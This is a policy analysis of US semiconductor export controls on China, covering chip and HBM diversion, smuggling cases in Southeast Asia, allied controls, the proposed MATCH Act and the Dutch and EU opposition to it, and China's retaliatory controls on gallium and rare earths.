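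BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. Foundries and packaging companies can no longer rely on their own transistor counts when the designer or its ultimate parent is based in certain countries. These include China and Russia, as well as five countries, Malaysia and Singapore among them, where the same rule began to require licences for AI chips. Designers covered by the change need BIS's approval or authorisation. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the change targets Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia, which could split a design into dies below the limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The article also warns that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies could lose business. Six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS had approved worldwide are Korean.

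According to TrendForce, CSIS warned that approved companies might be tempted to order chips from TSMC on Huawei's behalf, and that Huawei could try the same approach with Samsung or Intel.

### Samsung's memory

Huawei's processors also needed foreign memory. Moolenaar told the commerce secretary in December 2025 that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025). Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that one teardown of the Ascend 910C found older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 rules.

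Other Chinese companies could still buy HBM legally until BIS restricted it in December 2024. By then they had accumulated about 11.4 million stacks from Samsung, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. A 910C carries eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.4 million processors. The TSMC dies, which SemiAnalysis puts at 2.9 million, were enough for about the same number. Some of the memory must have gone to other Chinese chip designers, but together the two stockpiles contained most of what Huawei could not yet get in China.

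South Korea could have stopped these sales. CSIS found that the Korean government can require licences for goods that no international agreement covers. But Samsung was then struggling to sell its best HBM to Nvidia, and China provided about 30% of its HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Reuters. The government would have sacrificed this business for an American policy that did not yet exist.

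The United States could also have restricted Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) earlier, because Samsung makes it with American tools. BIS restricted AI processors in October 2022 but did not restrict HBM for another two years. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected restrictions. The same mistake of delaying controls had let Chinese factories stockpile machines in 2023, but this time Washington could have acted without waiting for an ally.

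The December 2024 rule applies even to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped from South Korea, though CSIS noted that the South Korean government might get an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. According to the research group Epoch AI, memory has since become the main constraint on Huawei's production. How long this lasts depends on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make HBM themselves.

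### Smuggling through third countries

Finished chips are much harder to control than the machines that make them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that chipmaking tools are heavy, few in number and difficult to install and maintain, while factories turn out millions of chips that are small and easy to hide.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show much more than that smuggling is probably a serious problem.

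Nvidia's sales figures don't show whether its chips are being smuggled. Customers who use Singapore as a billing address provided about 18% of its revenue, but only 1–2% came from goods shipped there, according to Fortune (2025). Some commentators have treated the difference as a sign of smuggling, but companies often pay through a Singapore office for servers that go directly to other countries, so the billing figures would look much the same without any smuggling.

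Investigations give firmer evidence about the routes. On 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described their inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, when BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The departments did not accuse Megaspeed of a specific crime. They also said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people, in six other or related investigations, with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars.

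Malaysia appears repeatedly in these cases:

- Malaysian police have been investigating American allegations of chip diversion since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The trade ministry is checking whether companies re-exported chips lawfully.
- In October 2026 customs officers seized 30 servers containing AI chips worth $12 million, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports.
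- On 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that servers with banned Nvidia chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, had serial numbers matching shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The report is in AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

A separate case in November involved 917 servers and led to charges against a Chinese national, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, the case would have involved more than 7,000 chips.

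The Malaysian government was best placed to stop the Gigabyte servers. Since July 2025 it has required permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips, so the servers should not have left Malaysia without one. The United States did not require a licence for ordinary sales to Malaysia until November 2026. It could have required one much sooner, because smuggling through the country was already a known concern.

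Singapore shows how much the enforcement of US controls abroad depends on local law. Its foreign minister said in February 2025 that the country had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, although it would not let companies use deception to evade them. That month, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers that may have contained Nvidia chips would go. Singapore would have found it harder to prosecute a smuggler who had not lied there.

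Some diversion starts inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that American companies with Chinese owners had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and leased or sold some to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). American officials could investigate those first buyers without foreign help. The November 2026 rule exempts American companies from its new licence requirement. Other rules still restrict companies with Chinese parents, but a seller has to discover the ownership first.

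### Taiwan's and South Korea's own controls

Taiwan restricts what its companies and citizens can do for China's chip industry, mostly through laws on investment, technology and employment. In early 2025 CSIS found that Taiwan was the only American ally with even partial controls on advanced chips that apply to China as a whole. Taiwan could also restrict named companies, but had not publicly done so to Chinese AI or chip firms.

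That changed in June 2025, when Taiwan's trade authority added 601 organisations from several countries, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, to its list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to export controlled high-technology goods to them. The authority said it acted to prevent arms proliferation and address other security concerns, and did not present the listing as a favour to Washington.

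The listing probably had little effect on TSMC, which American law already barred from supplying Huawei. It matters more for smaller Taiwanese companies. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that several of them were helping to build and equip chip factories linked to Huawei. Their chemicals and engineering may contain too little American technology for BIS to control.

South Korea's rules mainly protect Korean companies from competitors. Its industrial technology law requires official approval for some transfers of important technology abroad. According to an industry report cited by CSIS, the government has often used the law to keep technology from China. Prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with taking memory technology to Chinese firms. A Korean engineer can go to prison for helping a Chinese company learn to make DRAM, while for years Samsung could freely sell China the finished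 memory. The rules suit the aim of preserving Korea's lead in memory chips, but they do much less to limit China's computing power.

As of early 2025, South Korea had not publicly added any Chinese AI or chip companies to an export control list, although it had the power to do so. BIS therefore has to stop Korean HBM from reaching China, and it relies on Samsung and SK Hynix to check their customers.

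### Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to run some of their factories. Samsung makes a large part of its NAND flash in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes a large part of its DRAM in Wuxi and has a NAND plant in Dalian that it bought from Intel. All three factories need American tools and spare parts.

In 2023 BIS made the companies' one-year exemptions from its October 2022 rules indefinite. In August 2025 it announced that it would end them on 31 December. BIS called the exemptions a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, and said it intended to grant licences for what the factories needed to keep running, but not for expansion or technology upgrades. The Korean government replied that stable production at these plants mattered to the world's chip supply. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the United States had granted both companies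 annual approval to bring in tools during 2026. TSMC received a similar licence for its older-generation plant in Nanjing.

Requiring SK Hynix and Samsung to get annual permission to supply their factories in China gives Washington considerable influence over two companies whose memory it wants to keep out of Chinese AI processors. The threat to withhold permission is less useful because cutting off parts to the Wuxi plant would also make DRAM scarcer for American buyers and bring Chinese memory makers more customers. Gradually blocking upgrades is more realistic, since the factories would become less competitive over several years, giving both companies time to move production elsewhere.

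### How far do factories in the United States change this?

TSMC's first Arizona plant has mass-produced chips with a 4-nanometre process since late 2024. TSMC doesn't publish the plant's monthly output. It originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month, about an eighth of its companywide target for 3-nanometre chips alone, though some later press estimates are higher. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Arizona-made wafer of Blackwell processors in October 2025, but Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process that the plant doesn't have.

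The table gives the schedules that companies had announced by January 2026. Chip factories often open late, so the later dates are less reliable.

| Product or step | Company and place | Status or planned start |
|---|---|---|
| 4-nanometre chips | TSMC, Arizona | In volume production since late 2024 |
| 3-nanometre chips | TSMC, Arizona | Second half of 2027 |
| 2-nanometre and newer chips | TSMC, Arizona | Around the end of the decade |
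| Advanced packaging | Amkor, Arizona | Early 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Arizona | Applying for building permits |
| DRAM | Micron, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| HBM packaging | SK Hynix, Indiana | Second half of 2028 |

Until the packaging plants open, most AI dies made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to their memory. Even SK Hynix's Indiana plant will assemble HBM from DRAM made in South Korea. So AI processors are unlikely to go through all their main production stages in the United States before 2028, and even then only in limited numbers.

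Taiwan's government can also slow the move of chipmaking to the United States. In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described a policy of keeping TSMC's overseas plants two process generations behind its best ones at home. Taiwan regards its lead in chipmaking as part of its security, and the policy is also an export control that restricts the United States.

American officials are using trade policy to speed up investment in domestic chip manufacturing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2026 that a planned semiconductor tariff would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Such investment would mainly protect the United States against a war, blockade or earthquake that stopped production in Taiwan. It could also make American threats against foreign suppliers more credible,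 because the United States would suffer less if they stopped delivering.

Moving production to Arizona would do much less to keep chips from China. BIS has clearer jurisdiction over a die made in Arizona, and its agents can visit the factory without asking another government. But a front company like the one Huawei allegedly used would place its order in Taiwan, where TSMC might have more spare capacity once American customers had moved to Arizona. The chips smuggled through Malaysia already needed an American licence to enter China, so making them in Arizona would have changed nothing once the servers reached Malaysia.

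The US government treats American supply and Chinese sales as separate questions. In January 2026, it eased its policy on licensing some AI chips for China. Exporters must certify that American customers will face no delays and that the sales will not divert foundry capacity from more advanced chips, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). More production in Arizona would make both conditions easier to meet, so it could lead to more licensed sales to China.

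## Can Washington compel its allies to follow?

New chip factories in Arizona do not give Washington control over Dutch export licenses for lithography machines. Some members of Congress want to change that with the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), which would give allied governments a fixed number of days to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines.

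The act is not yet law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a softened version of the act (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Reuters). The House had not yet voted on the bill but could do so that week.

### From the April bill to the defence bill

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April with five other Republicans and five Democrats. Less than three weeks later, he offered the Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and the committee later approved a version of the bill.

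| Provision | Bill introduced on 2 April | Committee substitute, dated 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies list the tools and factories to control | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible date | 240 days | 300 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
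| Immersion DUV machines | All of them, by name | Apparently all of them, by reference to BIS's control list |
| Chipmakers covered whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if US controls already restricted them in January 2026 |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Press accounts often mention five Chinese companies. The first bill listed 15 in its nonbinding preamble and singled out five chipmakers in its binding part. Dropping Huawei and Hua Hong mainly helps factories that make older chips, because both versions cover any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced ones. Both also cover Chinese toolmakers, so they would close the gap that the 2023 arrangement left for components.

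The substitute no longer mentions immersion DUV machines, but it appears to cover the same ones as before. It cites the entry for older lithography machines in BIS's control list and strikes out the overlay limit, so an NXT:1980i would count, as would any less accurate immersion machine.

Other cuts did narrow the bill. The first version presumed that everything in a broad BIS category of less advanced tools was a chokepoint, while the substitute keeps only lithography machines from that category. The substitute also leaves out materials, which matter most to Japan. Another deleted clause would have covered any factory that a listed company had ever owned, and even the factories of firms that only had a joint research agreement with a listed company, links that hardly any exporter could have checked.

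The substitute also protects American toolmakers with a clause saying that nothing in it directs the government to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. Applied Materials and Lam could cite this clause if Washington tightened the rules for them and then failed to restrict Tokyo Electron.

In June Baumgartner filed a third version for the House defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It kept the 240 days and the 60-day extension but would require American agencies to consult allies when listing the tools. It would also let the agencies send key certifications and reports to Congress confidentially. Confidentiality would help a government that wanted to satisfy Washington without publicizing it in Beijing, as the Dutch and Japanese governments did in 2023.

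Sponsors of the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips wanted to attach them to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By mid-July Senate leaders planned to include all three in their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished. The Trump administration had not yet taken a public position on them. By late August the Senate's version included all three, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

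Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, still thought the act too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027. But the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), released later that day, included the act.

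The length of the deadline in that final text is less certain than the fact that it was included. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days, as in the bill of 2 April, while both later House versions give them 240. The negotiators may have followed the Senate's wording instead of the House committee's. Faisal also reports that they softened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban, which matches the committee substitute. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the softened act would still stop the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies may currently export to China.

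### What happens if an ally does not align

If the president signs the defence bill on 31 December 2026 with the committee substitute's deadlines, American agencies would have until 31 March 2027 to list the "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese factories that warrant controls. They would report to Congress on their diplomacy by 30 April. By 28 August, they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls, or name those that had not. An extension could move this to 27 October. With the 150-day deadline, the certification would be due on 30 May.

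A tool counts as a chokepoint under the act if China does not make it in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's, regardless of how many companies elsewhere sell it. The list can also include parts, and the substitute's suggested candidates include deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers. Any country that makes a listed part becomes an "allied supplier country", so Germany would probably have to comply too because of Zeiss and Trumpf.

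To meet the act's terms, allies must normally refuse to license chokepoint tools for anywhere in China. For the listed Chinese factories, they must normally refuse licences for practically everything, and require licences for servicing. A dry DUV machine, which needs no Dutch licence today, could still go to an independent Chinese maker of car chips, but normally not to SMIC. Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt.

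An ally could meet these demands without naming China in its law, since the act accepts any controls with "the same practical effect". This matters for the Netherlands, whose policy is officially neutral between countries. The Dutch government could keep its current control list for immersion machines and start refusing licences. For ordinary tools going to SMIC, it would need something more like the American Entity List.

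If the Netherlands did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to act against exports from Dutch territory. The law on foreign-made goods already gives it most of the authority it would need.

**Jurisdiction.** The act covers any item that the United States can bring under its export regulations. A machine qualifies if it has any controlled American content, instead of the usual 25% threshold, or if it contains a chip that was "presumptively" designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine would qualify, and because the chip's link to American technology is presumed, BIS would not have to trace a controller chip back to the factory that made it.

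BIS could remove the Netherlands from the list of 33 countries whose exporters do not need American licences under the December 2024 equipment rule. ASML would then need American permission to ship an immersion lithography machine from Veldhoven to China, and BIS would normally refuse. BIS could already remove the Netherlands without a new law, so the MATCH Act would mainly require it to do so by a certain date.

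**Components.** BIS could allow light sources to be exported from San Diego only on condition that ASML not put them into machines for China. This threat is far more usable than cutting ASML off entirely, because ASML would still receive light sources for machines going to Taiwan and South Korea.

**Servicing.** The act refers to General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to service, sell, finance or move an item while knowing that somebody has broken or is about to break the American export regulations in connection with it. If ASML shipped a machine without a required American licence, servicing it would be a further offence, even for a Dutch engineer using Dutch parts. But ASML delivered most of its machines in Chinese factories legally, so the prohibition would not cover them. To restrict servicing of those machines, the Commerce Department would have to write a new licence requirement,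 and its jurisdiction has so far been weakest over foreign engineers who use nothing American. If one country failed to align, this servicing rule would also apply to suppliers everywhere, including those in countries that had complied.

BIS would write to the chief executives of toolmakers and component makers in allied countries, setting out their obligations and the penalties. The letters would make it hard for them to plead ignorance later. Executives would also face personal risk, because criminal penalties include prison and the head of ASML, for example, would be within reach of US authorities when visiting the company's factories in Connecticut and California.

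Once the Dutch government adopted matching controls, American agencies could choose to lift the American ones after showing Congress their evidence. If the Dutch later weakened their controls, the agencies would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. Lenient licensing would count as weakening even if the Dutch rules stayed the same. American officials would therefore need to keep judging how Dutch officials handled individual license applications, and the Dutch government would probably resent this most.

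The April substitute does not stop sales that an ally allows between its signing and the deadline. Chinese factories would have eight to ten months' notice, and they used a similar delay in 2023 to buy as many machines as they could. American agencies do not have to show that they have taken steps against stockpiling unless they want the extension. If it chose to, the Dutch licensing office could prevent a rush for immersion machines by approving fewer of them.

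### The case for a deadline

The sponsors think the present arrangement is unfair to American companies and does not deprive China of much. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, Baumgartner says the act would stop China from buying the best chipmaking machines. His bill includes the phrase "level global playing field". The evidence behind the phrase comes from the House Select Committee, whose chairman, John Moolenaar, is a co-sponsor. The committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron were selling far more to restricted Chinese companies while American toolmakers sold less.

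The three chip measures in the defence bill have broad support. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three, as do the conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation. The groups wrote to House leaders in August that China was exploiting gaps in the controls on chips and tools.

The argument for compulsion also assumes that allies act only when they have to, and the historical record on this is mixed. The Dutch government withheld EUV machines in 2019 and agreed in January 2023 to restrict its best immersion machines, without any reported deadline. Only its September 2024 decision to require licenses for older machines looks like a response to a threat, and the Dutch gained an exemption from American licensing soon afterwards.

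That exemption is the best argument for a statute. A president can threaten allies and then grant exceptions, so allies have good reason to wait. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had told Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC he wanted to cancel the exemptions allowing their Chinese factories to receive American tools. BIS ended the Korean exemptions that year, but then gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual approvals. The result was closer supervision but no interruption of supplies. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington would also find a compromise for ASML.

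The MATCH Act would make compromise harder, since the Commerce Department could extend the deadline only once. It would also limit what the president could offer in talks with Beijing. The administration suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies after the trade truce of November 2025, but under the act it could not offer China a similar pause in restrictions on tools. Many of the sponsors would see that as an advantage, and it may explain why the administration was slow to take a position.

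The defence bill partly addresses one allied complaint. Dutch critics have asked why ASML should give up sales of older machines while Nvidia sells AI chips to China. The bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to McGuire. But Washington still considers licences for the older H200 case by case, and the restrictions on ASML could last almost five years.

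### The Dutch, European and industry case

The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act altogether. Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, and he and Trade Minister Sjoerdsma promised to do "everything in their power" to get the bill scrapped, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). In the week of the bill's release, Sjoerdsma left a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates for a last-minute trip to Washington, where he planned talks for 9 and 10 December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

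The government's main argument is that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. The Dutch already license immersion machines and share many American concerns, but the act would change the substance of their policy. Dutch officials now weigh each buyer and intended use. Under the act, they would have to adopt a presumption of denial for all of China, plus a much wider ban for certain factories. They would also have to keep that policy for as long as Congress required it, whatever Dutch voters or ministers thought.

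In Brussels, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in early December that allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation and should not impose them on each other. The act begins with months of diplomacy, which its sponsors can cite as consultation, but the United States has already fixed the result. The act requires agencies to assess what "additional incentives" allies would need, but the House versions provide no money or market access to offer them.

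Germany was already reluctant to restrict Zeiss in 2024. If Washington added optics and lasers to its list, German officials would have to decide about Zeiss and Trumpf directly instead of leaving the difficult choices to the Dutch. But Germany has already matched some American controls, so it does not object to alignment in principle.

ASML also opposes the act, calling it a terrible idea and arguing that a forced cutoff would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes. The company has an obvious financial interest, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, probably close to its whole Chinese business. The actual loss should be smaller, because ASML could still supply dry DUV machines to unlisted Chinese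 factories and keep serving foreign-owned plants. The Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales too.

Much of the American technology industry also opposed the three chip measures in July, though American toolmakers' interests are more mixed. The act would put their foreign competitors under the same rules, which Applied Materials' chief executive has wanted, but it would also extend the countrywide ban on American tools, and China is still a large market for them.

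Some Dutch members of parliament want European measures to protect companies such as ASML. One option is the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit this definition closely, because it would impose controls on Dutch exports if the Netherlands did not change its licensing policy and would allow their removal once it did. The EU could respond by imposing tariffs, limiting American services or excluding American companies from public contracts.

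It is uncertain whether the EU would act against American coercion. A large majority of member states would have to agree that coercion had taken place, and most of them have no chip-equipment maker to protect but export to the United States and rely on it for defence. The EU could also add the American chip rules to its Blocking Statute and forbid European companies to obey them, but ASML would then have to break either American or European law. European governments may gain more from threatening these measures while Congress is still negotiating than from using them later.

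### Which American parts could ASML and Tokyo Electron not replace?

Washington can have legal jurisdiction over a machine without being able to stop its production. A cheap chip can bring a Dutch machine under American law, but BIS can't cut off ASML's supply of cheap chips, because distributors all over the world sell them. Washington has physical leverage only where an American factory makes something that nobody else can soon supply. The parts suggested in the committee substitute are good candidates to check.

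| Part | What it does | Main alternatives to American supply | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV light source (San Diego) | Turns droplets of molten tin into a source of extreme ultraviolet light | None | Many years |
| DUV light source (San Diego) | Supplies the laser light for immersion and dry machines | Gigaphoton (Japan) | Probably one to three years |
| Radio-frequency generators and matching networks | Feed power into the gas that etches or deposits material | Daihen and Kyosan (Japan), Comet (Switzerland), Trumpf (Germany) | Perhaps a year or two for each tool |
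| Electrostatic chucks | Hold the wafer flat by electric charge | Several Japanese ceramics companies | Moderate, and easier for Japanese toolmakers |
| Optics for lithography | Focus the pattern on to the wafer | Zeiss (Germany) already supplies ASML | Not an American lever |

The times in the last column are rough judgements, since no toolmaker has had to make the switch. They depend more on proving that the new part behaves exactly like the old one than on finding a supplier. A small difference in how a generator delivers power changes the shape of the holes an etching machine cuts, so a chip factory may need months of test wafers before it trusts the new part.

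ASML is the more exposed of the two companies. It owns the San Diego business that makes its light sources, but they are still subject to American export law, and moving the work to Europe would mean rebuilding a specialised factory and workforce. ASML has no other source of light for its EUV machines. It could buy lasers for immersion machines going to China from Gigaphoton, which already supplies Japanese lithography companies. However, redesigning the machine around a different laser would take time, and Japan would be under the same American pressure to stop Gigaphoton from helping. The MATCH Act could therefore delay ASML's sales to China by restricting parts alone, but probably not for the Act's full five years.

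Tokyo Electron depends less on American parts. Japan has strong suppliers of power generators, chucks, valves and gas controls, so the company could probably build many of its etching and coating machines without American components within a couple of years. It would still struggle to find suitable chips made without American tools. Washington's stronger threat is to the company's business outside China. Micron and Intel are American, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all need American machines and goodwill. None of them would want a supplier that BIS had put on the Entity List.

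### What refusal would cost

ASML would almost certainly obey an American ban, because defying it would put most of its sales at risk to protect the one-fifth or so that come from China. It could be fined twice the value of each transaction, and without its San Diego operations it could not make EUV machines for anyone. Tokyo Electron would face a harder choice because it depends more on China, but it also earns more outside China than in it.

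The two governments probably could not save the sales by refusing to align. If the Dutch government did nothing, ASML would still lose most of them, and Dutch officials would lose control of the licensing as well. The act works through companies, which leaves governments to choose between running the restrictions themselves and letting BIS run them. A government could change that only by forbidding its companies to comply. European states did so over the Soviet pipeline in 1982, and Reagan gave way within months. But they wanted that pipeline built, while the Dutch government does not want SMIC to make better military chips, so it seems unlikely to order ASML to keep supplying SMIC.

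Pressuring allies would also hurt the United States. Allies could largely discount a threat to cut ASML off entirely, because a cutoff would hurt Nvidia's own suppliers. Conditions on light sources for machines bound for China are credible because they avoid this damage. Over time, though, every toolmaker would learn that using an American part can shut it out of a market, and those with good alternatives would start designing American parts out. MKS and Advanced Energy, the leading American makers of radio-frequency generators, could lose orders for machines that were never going to China.

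Washington would also need allied governments to help enforce the controls, but it cannot force them to. It can easily punish large, visible companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. But a Dutch workshop that makes precision motors, or a Japanese trading company that sells used etching machines, may have no American business, and only its own government can search its offices or stop its shipments. BIS already relies on foreign police and customs officers to find smuggled chips in Malaysia and Singapore. If Dutch and Japanese officials came to see the tool controls as an American imposition, they could formally comply with the new rules while putting little effort into finding the companies that broke them.

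## How does Chinese retaliation limit the United States and its allies?

A Dutch minister deciding whether to comply with the MATCH Act has to consider how China might respond, as well as the United States. China produces several cheap materials and parts that American and allied factories can't easily buy elsewhere, and since 2023 it has put export controls on more and more of them. In autumn 2025 the United States suspended one of its export controls in return for China delaying its newest ones. That autumn, European carmakers nearly ran out of basic chips because China had stopped one Dutch company's exports.

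### Gallium, germanium, rare earths and older chips

Manufacturers combine the metal gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make lasers, LEDs and radio chips, including military ones for which there is often no good substitute. AI processors are made of silicon, so losing gallium would not stop their production. In *Gallium*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly minerals review, Schnebele (2026) puts China's share of newly produced gallium at 99%, or about 900,000 kilograms in 2025. The United States used 19,000 kilograms and imported all of it.

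China's ban on gallium exports to the United States had the same weakness as American tool controls, because other countries kept selling. China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in August 2023, and it banned exports to the United States in December 2024, the day after BIS announced its equipment rules. But American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to an estimated 25,000 kilograms, at prices about 30% higher. China had directly supplied only 18% of American gallium metal imports from 2021 to 2024. The rest came from countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany, though much of that metal was presumably Chinese in origin.

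Replacing Chinese gallium looks feasible within two or three years. Idle plants outside China could make about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what the United States uses, and companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. These producers would need protection from low prices, because China has capacity for almost twice its current output.

China also produces about 60% of the world's germanium, which is used in infrared optics and optical fibre, although the U.S. Geological Survey's *Germanium* (2026) warns that production estimates are hard to verify. Germanium is mostly a by-product of zinc and coal, so new supply depends more on suitable smelters than on new mines.

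Rare earths are a more serious problem. China refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's newsletter *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's estimate is slightly lower. China also dominates heavy rare earths and makes roughly 90% of the strongest magnets. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including samarium, terbium and dysprosium, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026). In May, Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets.

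Japan's experience suggests how long it takes to replace Chinese supplies. Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over islands. Japan then financed an Australian producer, built stockpiles and learned to use less. Over the next decade, its dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60%, though it fell much less for heavy rare earths.

China's position in older chips comes partly from its factories, which have around a third of the world's capacity for making them, and partly from assembling chips made elsewhere. A chip made in Germany may go to China for packaging and testing before a European carmaker can use it. Other countries can do this work, but a carmaker has to test a replacement part before using it in an airbag or braking system.

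The replacement times below are rough judgements and assume that governments pay for new capacity.

| Item | China's position | Time to replace | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of new production | Two or three years | American defence electronics, makers of lasers and radio chips |
| Germanium | About 60% of production | A few years | Makers of infrared optics and optical fibre |
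| Heavy rare earths and magnets | Near-monopoly on heavy rare earths, roughly 90% of strong magnets | Most of a decade | Carmakers, weapons makers, toolmakers such as ASML |
| Older chips | About a third of capacity, and more of the assembly for some firms | Months for one part, years for a whole range | Carmakers, especially in Europe and Japan |

The United States is exposed to Chinese retaliation well beyond the chip industry. China is a major source of 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Value of U.S. mineral production rose last year*.

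### The exchange of autumn 2025

BIS's affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, according to DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). The rule also covered such subsidiaries in allied countries.

Ten days later China announced its broadest rare-earth controls. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made magnets, and parts containing them, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It also covered certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) compares these provisions with the American de minimis rule and foreign direct product rule. The notice included its own 50% ownership clause.

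China's threshold for requiring a permit was far lower than the American one. A €1,000 electric motor containing €1 of Chinese dysprosium would have needed a Chinese permit to go from the Netherlands to Taiwan. The usual American limit for such a motor would be €250 of controlled content. Chinese officials would have refused most exports to foreign military users. They would have decided case by case on exports used to make logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, to build the tools that make those chips, or to do AI research with possible military uses. In principle, China could have delayed parts for the factories that make Nvidia's processors.

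The ministry defended the controls much as BIS defends its own. It said that rare earths have both military and civilian uses and that controlling them is common international practice, according to SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls*.

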